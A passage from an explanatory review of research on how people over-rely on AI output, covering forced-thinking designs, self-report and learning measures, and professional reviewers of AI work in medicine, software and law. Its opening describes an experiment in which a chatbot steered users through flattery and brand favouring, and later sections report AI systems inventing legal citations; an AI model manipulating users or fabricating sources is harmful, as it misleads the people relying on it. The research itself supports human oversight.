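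*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a program that scans a person's conversation with a chatbot and warns of attempts to manipulate them. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A control group followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who saw a warning as the steering happened. People who saw the same kind of warning but had to write a reply did not differ reliably from the control group.

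The researchers also found no reliable difference between the two groups that saw warnings, so the results don't show that writing a reply cancelled the benefit. With 30 people in each group, they could detect only fairly large effects. They hypothesize that writing may use up attention that people need to examine the message. Other participants, who learned about the tactics beforehand, spotted more of the manipulation but followed the chatbot about as often as the control group, much as the *EduPanel* experts noticed errors without changing their ratings.

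A warning slows people down and also tells them that something may be wrong with this particular message. An accurate warning can help even someone who doesn't think hard about it. But every decision in the experiment followed an attempt at manipulation, so the results don't show whether the warnings would also put people off good advice.

Designers can also force effort by giving only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The full explanation probably made the answer easy to check, as in the mazes of Vasconcelos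 and colleagues. If so, leaving part of it out gave people less information and made checking harder.

### When people decide first and still give way

Asking people to decide first ought to help, because the AI's answer can then conflict with their own, and such conflicts are one of the things that prompt slow thinking. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, more than a third of whom were final-year medical students. The physicians judged whether 40 recordings of heart sounds were normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's answer first.

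The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it got steadily worse during the experiment. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, then six, then five, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures of the sound on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign of a fault.

Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last ten recordings, the physicians who decided first got 52% right and the others got 65%. The AI was wrong on all ten and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an agreement with the AI. The overreliance rates were therefore about 48% for those who decided first and 35% for the others. With 24 people in each group, the gap in this one block could be due to chance, but there is no sign that deciding first reduced overreliance.

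The physicians' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but the physicians became less confident in them. From the second block onwards, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones because they were giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted their own judgment when they should have doubted the AI.

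Given what they had been told, this was reasonable. Suppose a physician is right three times in four, the AI is right 96 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right about nine times in ten. Disagreement gives the physician a reason to think again, but if she decides by comparing track records, she will side with the AI. Likewise, many students in Jones and colleagues' experiment gave up an answer they had been almost certain of when the AI had a good track record.

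Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes, although a long run of disagreements should eventually have made them question the record. None of them learned the right answers as they went along, so they had no way of knowing whether they or the AI had been wrong in each disagreement.

The two groups may also have differed less than the design suggests. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first could replay the recording as often as they liked, so careful ones could still form their own views. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may matter more when people would otherwise not look at the case at all.

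Deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps most when people can then check which answer is right. It reduced overreliance in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, where people could look up the treatment rules on the screen. A physician listening to a heart murmur has no such rules to look up.

### An AI that sometimes gives no answer

Withholding the AI's answer altogether is a more drastic way to make someone think for herself. Some developers are working on systems that abstain when their answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI that gave Anna 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones withheld 20 of them, 12 of which were wrong. Anna would accept the other 80 as before, and 72 of them would be right. She would beat her earlier total of 80 if she got more than 8 of the 20 questions the AI left to her right. She would also have less reason to check the answers she saw, because only one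 in ten would be wrong instead of one in five.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to an AI that abstains. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's response. One group received advice on every decision. For the other, the AI withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. This second group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

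Among the 30% of participants who rated their financial skill highest, 53% of those with the abstaining AI switched, compared with 38% of those who received advice every time. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstaining AI seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice. On questions they had first answered badly, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first withheld any (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% with the abstaining AI and 41% with constant advice. These comparisons involve few people.

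The experts with the abstaining AI also reported less mental effort, which fits the researchers' view that judging one recommendation after another wears experts out. But they estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point gap. When the abstaining AI gave no advice, the other group still received a recommendation for an equally good alternative, which may have struck some experts as pointless. The researchers found no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

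The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. Experts would have accepted more recommendations whether they weighed each one carefully or had gone back to trusting the AI. An AI that abstains may reduce underreliance among experts but also make them more likely to accept its advice when it is confidently wrong.

### What a forced step gives, and what it can't

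A forced step mostly helps with ability, one of the two conditions for analytical checking, by giving the reviewer time and sometimes an independent first answer. A reviewer who doesn't want to use these can usually get past the step without thinking.

| Forced step | What a willing reviewer gains | How an unwilling one gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Click to see the AI's answer | A chance to think first | Clicks at once |
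| Decide first | An answer to compare with the AI's | Enters a guess, then switches |
| Wait 30 seconds | Time to form a view | Reads email |
| Name an assumption in the plan | Something specific to check | Picks any option |
| Write a reply to a warning | A reason to reread the message | Types a few words |

Forcing people to stop and think doesn't give them knowledge they lack. If Dan has to enter the tax on a Japanese invoice before seeing the AI's figure, he will guess and then, sensibly, accept the AI's figure. He may not learn anything from doing this, either. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos (one of Buçinca's co-authors) and Lena Mamykina reported three experiments on nutrition decisions. People who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation made better choices but learned nothing, even if they had decided first. People who saw only the explanation, and had to work out the answer themselves,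 made better choices and also learned. Giving people the reasons but not the answer may therefore gradually build their ability to check the AI, which a delay does not.

A forced step also gives people no stake in the result. These experiments gave people the same incentives with or without a forced step, so the results can't show whether forcing works better for people who have something to lose, as the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) suggests it should.

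People may also learn to go through the step automatically. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give to language models, mentions studies in which forcing made automation bias worse, including through "alert fatigue" among physicians. Computer security researchers have studied this habituation more directly. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up message many times, then changed part of its text. People who had seen the message more often were more likely to miss the change. Repetition had less effect with some versions that made people interact with the text itself.

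By comparison, the experiments with AI were short. Buçinca and colleagues' participants saw 13 meals with each design, including one for practice, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants answered their prompts on five tasks. Ghosh's participants often examined more than one assumption when the software required only one, so they weren't just clicking through. But they worked for only an hour, could earn a bonus for good feedback, and had no long queue of further drafts. An employee who sees the same question forty times a day may answer it less carefully after a few weeks.

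A forced step takes time even when the AI is right. Suppose it lowers Dan's acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points, as it did with the meals, and an uncaught error still costs $100. If the AI is wrong on 2% of invoices, the step saves 32 cents an invoice, or less than ten seconds of his time if a $2 check takes him a minute. At the one-in-four error rate in Buçinca's experiment, it would save $4 an invoice. Both figures assume the step never makes him reject a correct invoice.

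Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose adaptive designs, which would use the strictest steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The choice might depend on the AI's confidence and on how much the person enjoys thinking. If the AI could pick out a tenth of Dan's invoices that contained half of its errors, a forced step would save $1.60 on each of those and about 18 cents on each of the others. Dan would see the step less often and might take longer to get used to it. But he might also learn that invoices without a forced step are the ones with high AI confidence and stop checking them altogether, so the AI's high-confidence errors would go through.

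## Self-reports and direct measures of thinking

Dan's software can record that he entered a tax figure and waited 30 seconds before he approved an invoice, but not what he was thinking about. Similarly, in most experiments, researchers see which answers people accept and infer how hard they thought. Some researchers have tried to get more direct evidence, either by asking people about their thinking or by measuring something that thinking should produce, such as new knowledge.

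### Four ways to accept a wrong answer

Suppose Dan's AI enters 20% tax on an invoice that should have 10%, and four reviewers approve it. Eva clicks "approve" without reading. Finn had already worked out 20% himself, by making the same mistake as the AI. Grace looks up the tax rule but misreads it. Anna tested the AI for a month, found its tax figures reliable, and now accepts them all.

| Reviewer | Time spent | Opened the tax rule | Could explain the figure afterwards |
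|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Seconds | No | No |
| Finn | Minutes | No | Yes |
| Grace | Minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Anna | Seconds | No | No |

All four overrelied on the AI, but only Eva never thought about whether to rely on it. Timing them would distinguish her from Finn and Grace, and a log of opened pages would identify Grace. Nothing in the table distinguishes Eva from Anna, because they differ only in their reasons. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask them, or make the AI worse and see whether Anna noticed and changed her policy.

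The same problem arises with longer work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, point out that someone who uses an AI's text without editing it may first have judged carefully that it needed no changes. The finished text would be the same if they had used it without that judgment.

### What knowledge workers report

Lee and colleagues therefore surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. Each person described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples. For each example, people answered yes or no when asked if they had done any critical thinking. They also rated, on five-point scales, their confidence that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output.

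People reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples (59%). This isn't a checking rate, because people chose which tasks to describe and counted activities such as improving a prompt as critical thinking. But the most common activities look like checking. In their written answers, 125 people described testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. One nurse compared a ChatGPT leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines.

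The researchers then estimated how each rating related to the odds that a person reported critical thinking. The odds ratios below come from converting their coefficients.

| Rating | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task (one point higher) | × 0.50 |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI (one point higher) | × 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output (one point higher) | × 1.36 |
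| General tendency to reflect on work (one standard deviation higher) | × 1.68 |
| General trust in generative AI (one standard deviation higher) | × 0.99 |

Someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on one task would have about a 43% chance on a similar task where she was one point more confident in the AI. General trust in AI added no predictive power once the statistical model included confidence in the AI on that task.

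These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. A person who is confident in the AI may check less, but a person who has checked and found mistakes will also be less confident in it. The link with confidence in one's own ability fits the idea that people check what they know how to check, although people can feel able to do a task when they aren't.

The survey also asked how much effort six kinds of thinking took with AI compared with working without it. Most people reported less effort, including 79% for understanding and organising information and 55% for evaluating, the kind of thinking closest to checking. About 16% said that evaluating took more effort. Less effort could mean that the AI made the same thinking easier, that it did some of the thinking, or that people thought less. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents confused the effort of doing a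 task with the effort of thinking critically about it.

People also wrote about what kept them from thinking critically, and the researchers sorted their answers into three groups.

| Barrier | What people described | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | They trusted the AI with this task | 83 |
| Awareness | The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Awareness | The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
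| Motivation | They lacked time | 44 |
| Motivation | Checking was not part of their job | 11 |
| Ability | They couldn't easily inspect the answer | 58 |
| Ability | They couldn't easily improve the answer | 72 |

The counts include only what respondents thought to write down, so some of the other 275 may also have lacked time. Lee and colleagues treat lack of time as a motivation barrier, whereas in the ELM it limits ability. One sales representative's account fits both descriptions. They said they used AI to save time and risked losing their job if they missed their daily quota, so they had little room to think over the results.

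Awareness is the most useful addition to the theories. A person can have a good reason to check an AI's answer, and the means to do it, and still not think of it. One respondent, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, said that critical thinking never came to mind because it hadn't seemed relevant. This fits dual-process theory better than the cost-benefit account, unless the person had earlier decided that such tasks weren't worth checking.

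The survey can't show how well people checked, because the researchers didn't know which of the AI's answers were right. Someone who reported thinking carefully may still have missed an error, as Grace did.

### Students who lost track of their own code

Reliance on AI can build up over months, but a survey answer describes only one moment. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who spent a term designing and building a web application in teams. The course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and, at the end, held four focus groups with eight of the 16 teams.

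Twenty of the students had no web development experience, and some described deadlines that left them no time to learn. They used AI to get the project running, ended up with code they didn't understand, and then depended on AI to fix it. When the moderator asked one group what they did with output they didn't know how to validate, one student said they would try to keep going, another suggested crossing your fingers, and four more nodded. A student in another group, asked about verifying the AI's answers, described trying a different AI model, which gave similar answers.

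These students knew that the AI could be wrong, but they lacked the knowledge and time to check it. Some also said that they had stopped caring about the project or felt no ownership of it. The ELM treats motivation and ability as separate conditions, but in these accounts a lack of ability seems to have weakened motivation, since a student who can't follow her team's code has little reason to take pride in it.

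Some students recovered. One team had accepted the AI's code without caring what was in it until the project failed badly just before the first deadline. The members then spent three hours together watching tutorials on the programming framework they were using. They had to learn the framework themselves before they could judge that the AI couldn't handle it without more guidance. The teachers had also relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI, and one student said the lighter workload left time for research instead of just asking the AI to do things.

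Cassee and colleagues interpreted these accounts as surrender, a word they hadn't used with the students, and they don't claim to know how many students it describes. They excluded teams with serious conflicts, and the students spoke from memory in front of their teammates. The study offers a plausible account of how reliance deepens, but it covered one course and can't show how common this is.

### Why intending to use a chatbot isn't checking it

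Many surveys that apply the ELM to technology follow a design that Anol Bhattacherjee and Clive Sanford used in their 2006 paper, *Influence Processes for Information Technology Acceptance*. They asked staff at a government agency about a new document system, using ratings of the arguments for the system as a proxy for the central route and ratings of whoever recommended it as a proxy for the peripheral route. The outcome was whether staff found the system useful and meant to use it. Surveys of chatbot users can follow the same design by asking how good the chatbot's information is, how credible it seems and whether people plan to keep using it.

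A strong link between rated information quality and intention to use a chatbot doesn't show that people took the central route. Someone can rate information as accurate because it reads well, which is a judgment from a cue. Unlike the graduation exam experiment, these surveys don't vary the arguments, so we can't tell from them whether a rating came from a cue or from careful reading. Intention to use a chatbot is also a poor measure of whether people check its answers. Ben might plan to use the AI every day because he checks it, but someone who never checks might plan to use it just as often.

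Comments that people post about AI-made content are incomplete evidence of how carefully people read it. A researcher can code whether a comment addresses the argument or only the fact that an AI made it, and a person who disputes a particular claim has evidently read that claim. But most readers leave no comment, and one who writes only "AI rubbish" may have read the whole piece.

### Learning as a sign of thinking

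A better approach is to measure an effect of careful reading, such as learning. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) did this in the nutrition experiments they report in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*. Participants chose which of two meals had more of some nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first question before getting any help, the second with help, and the third afterwards with new meals. Anyone who had taken in the fact should do better on the third.

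The researchers compared three designs for AI help against two kinds of ordinary feedback. Both kinds showed people whether they had been right, and one also included the same explanation the AI gave. The score is the share of possible improvement that people achieved, so going from 50% right to 75% right scores 0.5.

| What the AI gave | Learning with AI | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
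|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Both, after the person's own first answer (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people answer the question in front of them (scores of 0.34 to 0.42, against 0.11 to 0.18 with feedback alone). But when the AI recommended an answer along with its explanation, people learned no more than they did from being told "correct" or "not quite". With only the explanation, they learned about as much as from feedback that included it. The explanation was the same in every case, so people must have made less use of it when it came with a recommendation. A repeat of this last experiment with new participants produced the same pattern.

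Deciding first reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but here it produced no measurable learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may lead people to reflect on what they already know, and so trust their own judgment more, without studying what the AI tells them. If so, people can overrely less without examining the AI's reasons more closely.

Learning is also a limited measure of checking. The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants had read that it might not be. If it had wrongly explained that avocados contain little fat, an attentive reader who believed it would have learned something false. So learning shows that people processed the explanation, but not that they questioned it. A person might also check a claim properly and then forget it, so a lack of learning doesn't show a lack of checking. People who enjoy thinking learned more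 from the explanation-only design (0.39, against 0.26 for others), so the design probably doesn't make everyone think equally hard.

### Confidence as a sign of doubt

A person's confidence can show whether an answer struck her as wrong even though she accepted it. In 2013, Wim De Neys and colleagues found that people who wrongly answered ten cents to the bat and ball problem were less confident than people who solved a version in which the obvious answer was correct, so many of those who got it wrong seem to have sensed a problem. Researchers could run a similar test with AI by comparing people's confidence in the right and wrong answers they accept. The early signs aren't encouraging. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants' confidence didn't reliably fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

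In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after taking advice on each event. The advice was a plan from GPT-4, the same for everyone, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step.

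In the first study, 200 people could ask for the advice or ignore it, and they asked for it on 81% of the events. Those who were more confident in the AI were more likely to ask, and those who were more confident in themselves were less likely to. The same two kinds of confidence predicted critical thinking in Lee and colleagues' survey, but here they predicted behavior that the researchers observed.

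People who asked for advice might differ in many ways from those who didn't, so in a second study the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not on two of the four events. They also removed two more steps from the advice.

| Second study | With AI advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a model plan that people's plans covered | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Share of the removed steps that people included | 17.9% | 24.7% |

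The removed steps are a clever measure because the AI couldn't have supplied them, so someone who includes one has thought about the event herself. People with advice wrote fuller plans but supplied fewer of the removed steps, and Colombatto and colleagues conclude that they weren't checking the output thoroughly. That is probably right for many of them, but even people working alone left out three quarters of these steps, and a person could read the AI's plan carefully and decide it needed nothing more. A language model also scored the plans, which may have added some error.

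The claims about confidence need more caution. The paper reports that receiving advice increases people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The first claim holds up, since people who received advice ended up more confident in the AI than people who didn't. But the two groups didn't differ on average in their confidence in themselves (p = 0.999). The paper bases the second claim on the finding that people's later confidence tracked their earlier confidence less closely when they had advice. That would happen if the advice reassured people who were unsure and slightly unsettled people who were sure, so it doesn't show a general rise. The advice also didn't change how confident people felt before the last event, which everyone planned alone.

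The first study also suggested that AI advice makes people worse at judging how well they are doing. Among those who asked for advice, the more confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans. The second study didn't find this, so the pattern in the first may reflect who asks for help more than how the help affects them.

### Recording the brain

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tried to observe mental effort more directly. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), they recorded electrical activity at the scalp while 54 people wrote short essays. Three groups of 18 used ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools, and each group kept the same method for all three sessions. The researchers estimated how strongly activity at each electrode influenced activity at the others. These connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools.

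A simpler test, asking people to quote from the essay they had just written, may be more informative. It doesn't need a theory of what brain signals mean, and other researchers can easily repeat it. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Like the learning scores, this suggests that the ChatGPT users hadn't taken in much of the text.

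The paper is a preprint, and its claims about long-term harm, which the researchers call "cognitive debt", rest on its weakest data. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which nine ChatGPT users wrote unaided and nine people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The people who started unaided had also practised writing that way three times, so one would expect them to do better at it than people trying it for the first time. In a published commentary, Milan Stankovic and colleagues raise concerns about the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, and the consistency and reproducibility of the results, and they recommend a more conservative interpretation.

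Even a large and careful version of the experiment would be hard to interpret. Composing sentences and pasting them involve different amounts of typing, reading and remembering, so brain activity should differ between them whether or not people think critically about the result. The experiment may show that people do less mental work when a chatbot writes for them, which few would dispute. But because the essays had no planted errors, it can't show whether people would have caught a mistake.

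### Where people look and how long they take

Eye-tracking shows what people looked at, and when, without relying on their own accounts. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Shiye Cao and Chien-Ming Huang (2022) recorded people's gaze while they solved spatial puzzles with an AI's suggestions. The larger the share of time people spent looking at the suggestion, the more often they agreed with it. So looking longer at an AI's answer doesn't necessarily mean examining it more critically. In Dan's case, it would matter whether he looked back and forth between the tax figure and the purchase order.

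Looking at the right evidence doesn't always prevent overreliance either. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. People had to open the relevant readings on the screen to verify a diagnosis, so the software recorded every check. Some people followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Their behavior, which resembles Grace's, suggests that overreliance doesn't always come from not bothering to look. Perhaps they opened the readings out of routine, or expected them to agree with the aid and saw what they expected.

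Response time is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. Eva and Anna both approve the invoice in seconds, so a short time doesn't distinguish them. A long time doesn't show successful thinking either, and it can include time away from the task. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment used their full three minutes on each passage and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. Comparing one person's times across answers is more informative. If she takes longer over the AI's wrong answers than over right ones of the same length and difficulty, something about them has probably caught her attention, even if she goes on to accept them. If her times are the same, either she isn't checking or the errors look no different to her.

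### When people's accounts and their behaviour disagree

The Victoria students' self-reports depended heavily on what they were asked. In the surveys after each phase of the project, nearly all agreed that AI had saved time or helped their team reach its goals. About 15 each time disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture, but the fixed-choice answers otherwise gave little sign of the shame and confusion that came out in the focus groups. Cassee and colleagues conclude that surveys like theirs can't detect surrender.

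The students also repeatedly denied letting the AI make decisions about the design. Yet one wrote of using it to find out which files the system's backend needed and what to put in them, and those choices settled much of the design. The researchers don't think the students were misrepresenting what they did. The students were under pressure and working in an unfamiliar area, and may not have recognised these choices as decisions. If a questionnaire had asked whether the AI had decided anything important, they would have honestly but wrongly answered no.

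People can also misjudge how long their work takes. In an experiment in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to suppose that people have become better at judging their own effort. This matters for Lee and colleagues' survey, in which people compared the effort of doing a task with AI to the effort of doing it without, which many of them presumably hadn't done recently.

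The mismatch can go the other way. The people in Manzey's experiments who opened every reading but missed the planted error could truthfully say that they had checked, and a log of their clicks would have matched that report. Their checking had failed, but this could be detected only by testing whether they caught the error.

Lee and colleagues recommend that future studies use think-aloud protocols, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. This would distinguish Eva from Anna, and researchers could plant errors and watch the screen in the same session. But people who have to talk through their reasoning may reason more than they would on their own. Eva, for example, might read an invoice she would normally approve unread, because she would find it awkward to approve it in silence beside a researcher.

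## Professionals checking AI at work

Most participants in the experiments had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. People who review AI output for a living have training, and their mistakes can harm a patient or end a career. They seem to meet both conditions for analytical checking, yet they often don't check well, for reasons that differ between professions.

### Radiologists

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, each radiologist also saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, which gave the system a good reputation, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

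| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.5 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6.1 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 27.8 points |

The last column assumes that every mistaken rating copied the suggestion. Some probably didn't, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher, but the least experienced radiologists may have accepted wrong suggestions almost as readily as right ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions, so a lack of skill can't fully explain the errors unless those scans were unusually hard.

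In this reader study, the radiologists rated scans for research, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. There was no real AI, and the suggestions attributed to it were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

In a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) in brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless spot. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when they saw its false alarms. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Unlike the mammogram experts, these experts were not swayed, possibly because a reader can examine a marked spot directly, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up the whole scan. But with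 so few readers, these experts may just have been particularly good.

Warnings don't seem to stop professionals from relying too much on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

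Studies of automation bias can count mistakes that had nothing to do with the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong one, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Studies in real clinics have had more favourable results, though they measure something else. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the system first scored the risk and marked suspicious areas, and most women's scans then went to one radiologist. In 2025 the team reported that screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

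That result doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong "low risk" score. Better evidence comes from interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because a woman notices a lump. In 2026 the team reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the AI group's radiologists missed more cancers than two readers working without AI. A radiologist who deferred to the AI too often could still be part of a good system, just as Anna's policy is good when the AI is accurate enough.

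There is also some evidence that relying on AI weakens people's ability to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so the patients may have differed.

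In medicine, ability was the condition that varied. Less experienced readers deferred to the AI more, and there is little reason to think they cared less. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did not obviously lack either ability or motivation. But they had just seen the system get ten scans right, and a good record can be enough to make a competent person stop checking, as it was for the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

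### Programmers

Most programmers submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reads, comments on and approves before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers met the goal in about ten months, and by then the company was labelling roughly 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

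Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table's counts are approximate because they come from applying the researchers' percentages to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and 310 in the later period.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
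| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

There were one and a half times as many reviewers, so the 65 pull requests with comments come to about 43 per original reviewer, hardly more than before. People seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before, and nearly all the extra pull requests were approved without comment or went through with no human review. AI reviewers filled part of the gap, examining 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

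Reviewers who approve a pull request without commenting may still have read the code. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving twice as many as before, which is hard to explain if each approval got the same attention.

He and his colleagues also checked whether more bad code was getting through. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed fairly steady, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers took this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, which seems right, because a lot of broken code would probably have led to many reverts.

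The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence about checking. The merge rate counts what reviewers decided, so it would stay high if they approved everything. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it, which busy people may do less often. Even if people noticed every fault, a steady revert rate could hide worse checking. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pull requests used to be faulty and reviewers caught 6. Suppose also that AI now writes better code, so that only 6 are faulty, but reviewers catch just 2. Four faults get through in both cases, so the revert rate wouldn't change, but the overreliance rate would have risen from 40% (4 of 10) to 67% (4 of 6).

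Reviewers at this company mainly lacked the ability to check AI's work, because they were short of time. They don't seem to have been indifferent to its mistakes. When they did review an AI-labelled pull request, they wrote about 9% more comments than on other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to merging.

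Reviewers may also have been less motivated, because the goal counted merged pull requests and reading a colleague's code did nothing for their own count. The researchers didn't ask reviewers why they approved changes without comment. Late in the period, the company began to let automated systems approve some changes, so part of the decline in human review was a management decision rather than a lapse. The evidence comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

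### Lawyers

Anyone with access to a legal database can usually check in a few minutes whether a cited court case exists. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can face a fine, a suspension or public embarrassment. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts very little overreliance on AI for case citations.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found, or in some cases suspected, that someone had relied on material an AI had made up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the list had 2,203 entries by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, sorted the American entries by who had made the mistake. People representing themselves accounted for 885. Entries involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

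People who represent themselves in court often can't check the cases that AI cites. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that they have no subscription to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Lawyers can't give either reason for not checking.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up the roughly 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% were fake with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. If the errors are independent, checking every citation in a 20-citation brief from GPT-5.1 would turn up at least one fake about 74% of the time.

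Suppose that looking up a citation takes $15 of a lawyer's time and that she loses $3,000 if a court notices a fake, the median Vaquill found in American cases where lawyers had to pay. Checking is then worthwhile if courts notice more than about one fake in 13 at GPT-5.1's error rate, or about two in five at GPT-4o's best rate. Counting the damage to her reputation or her client would lower both thresholds. So a lawyer who skips the check as a calculated risk has probably misjudged how often the AI is wrong.

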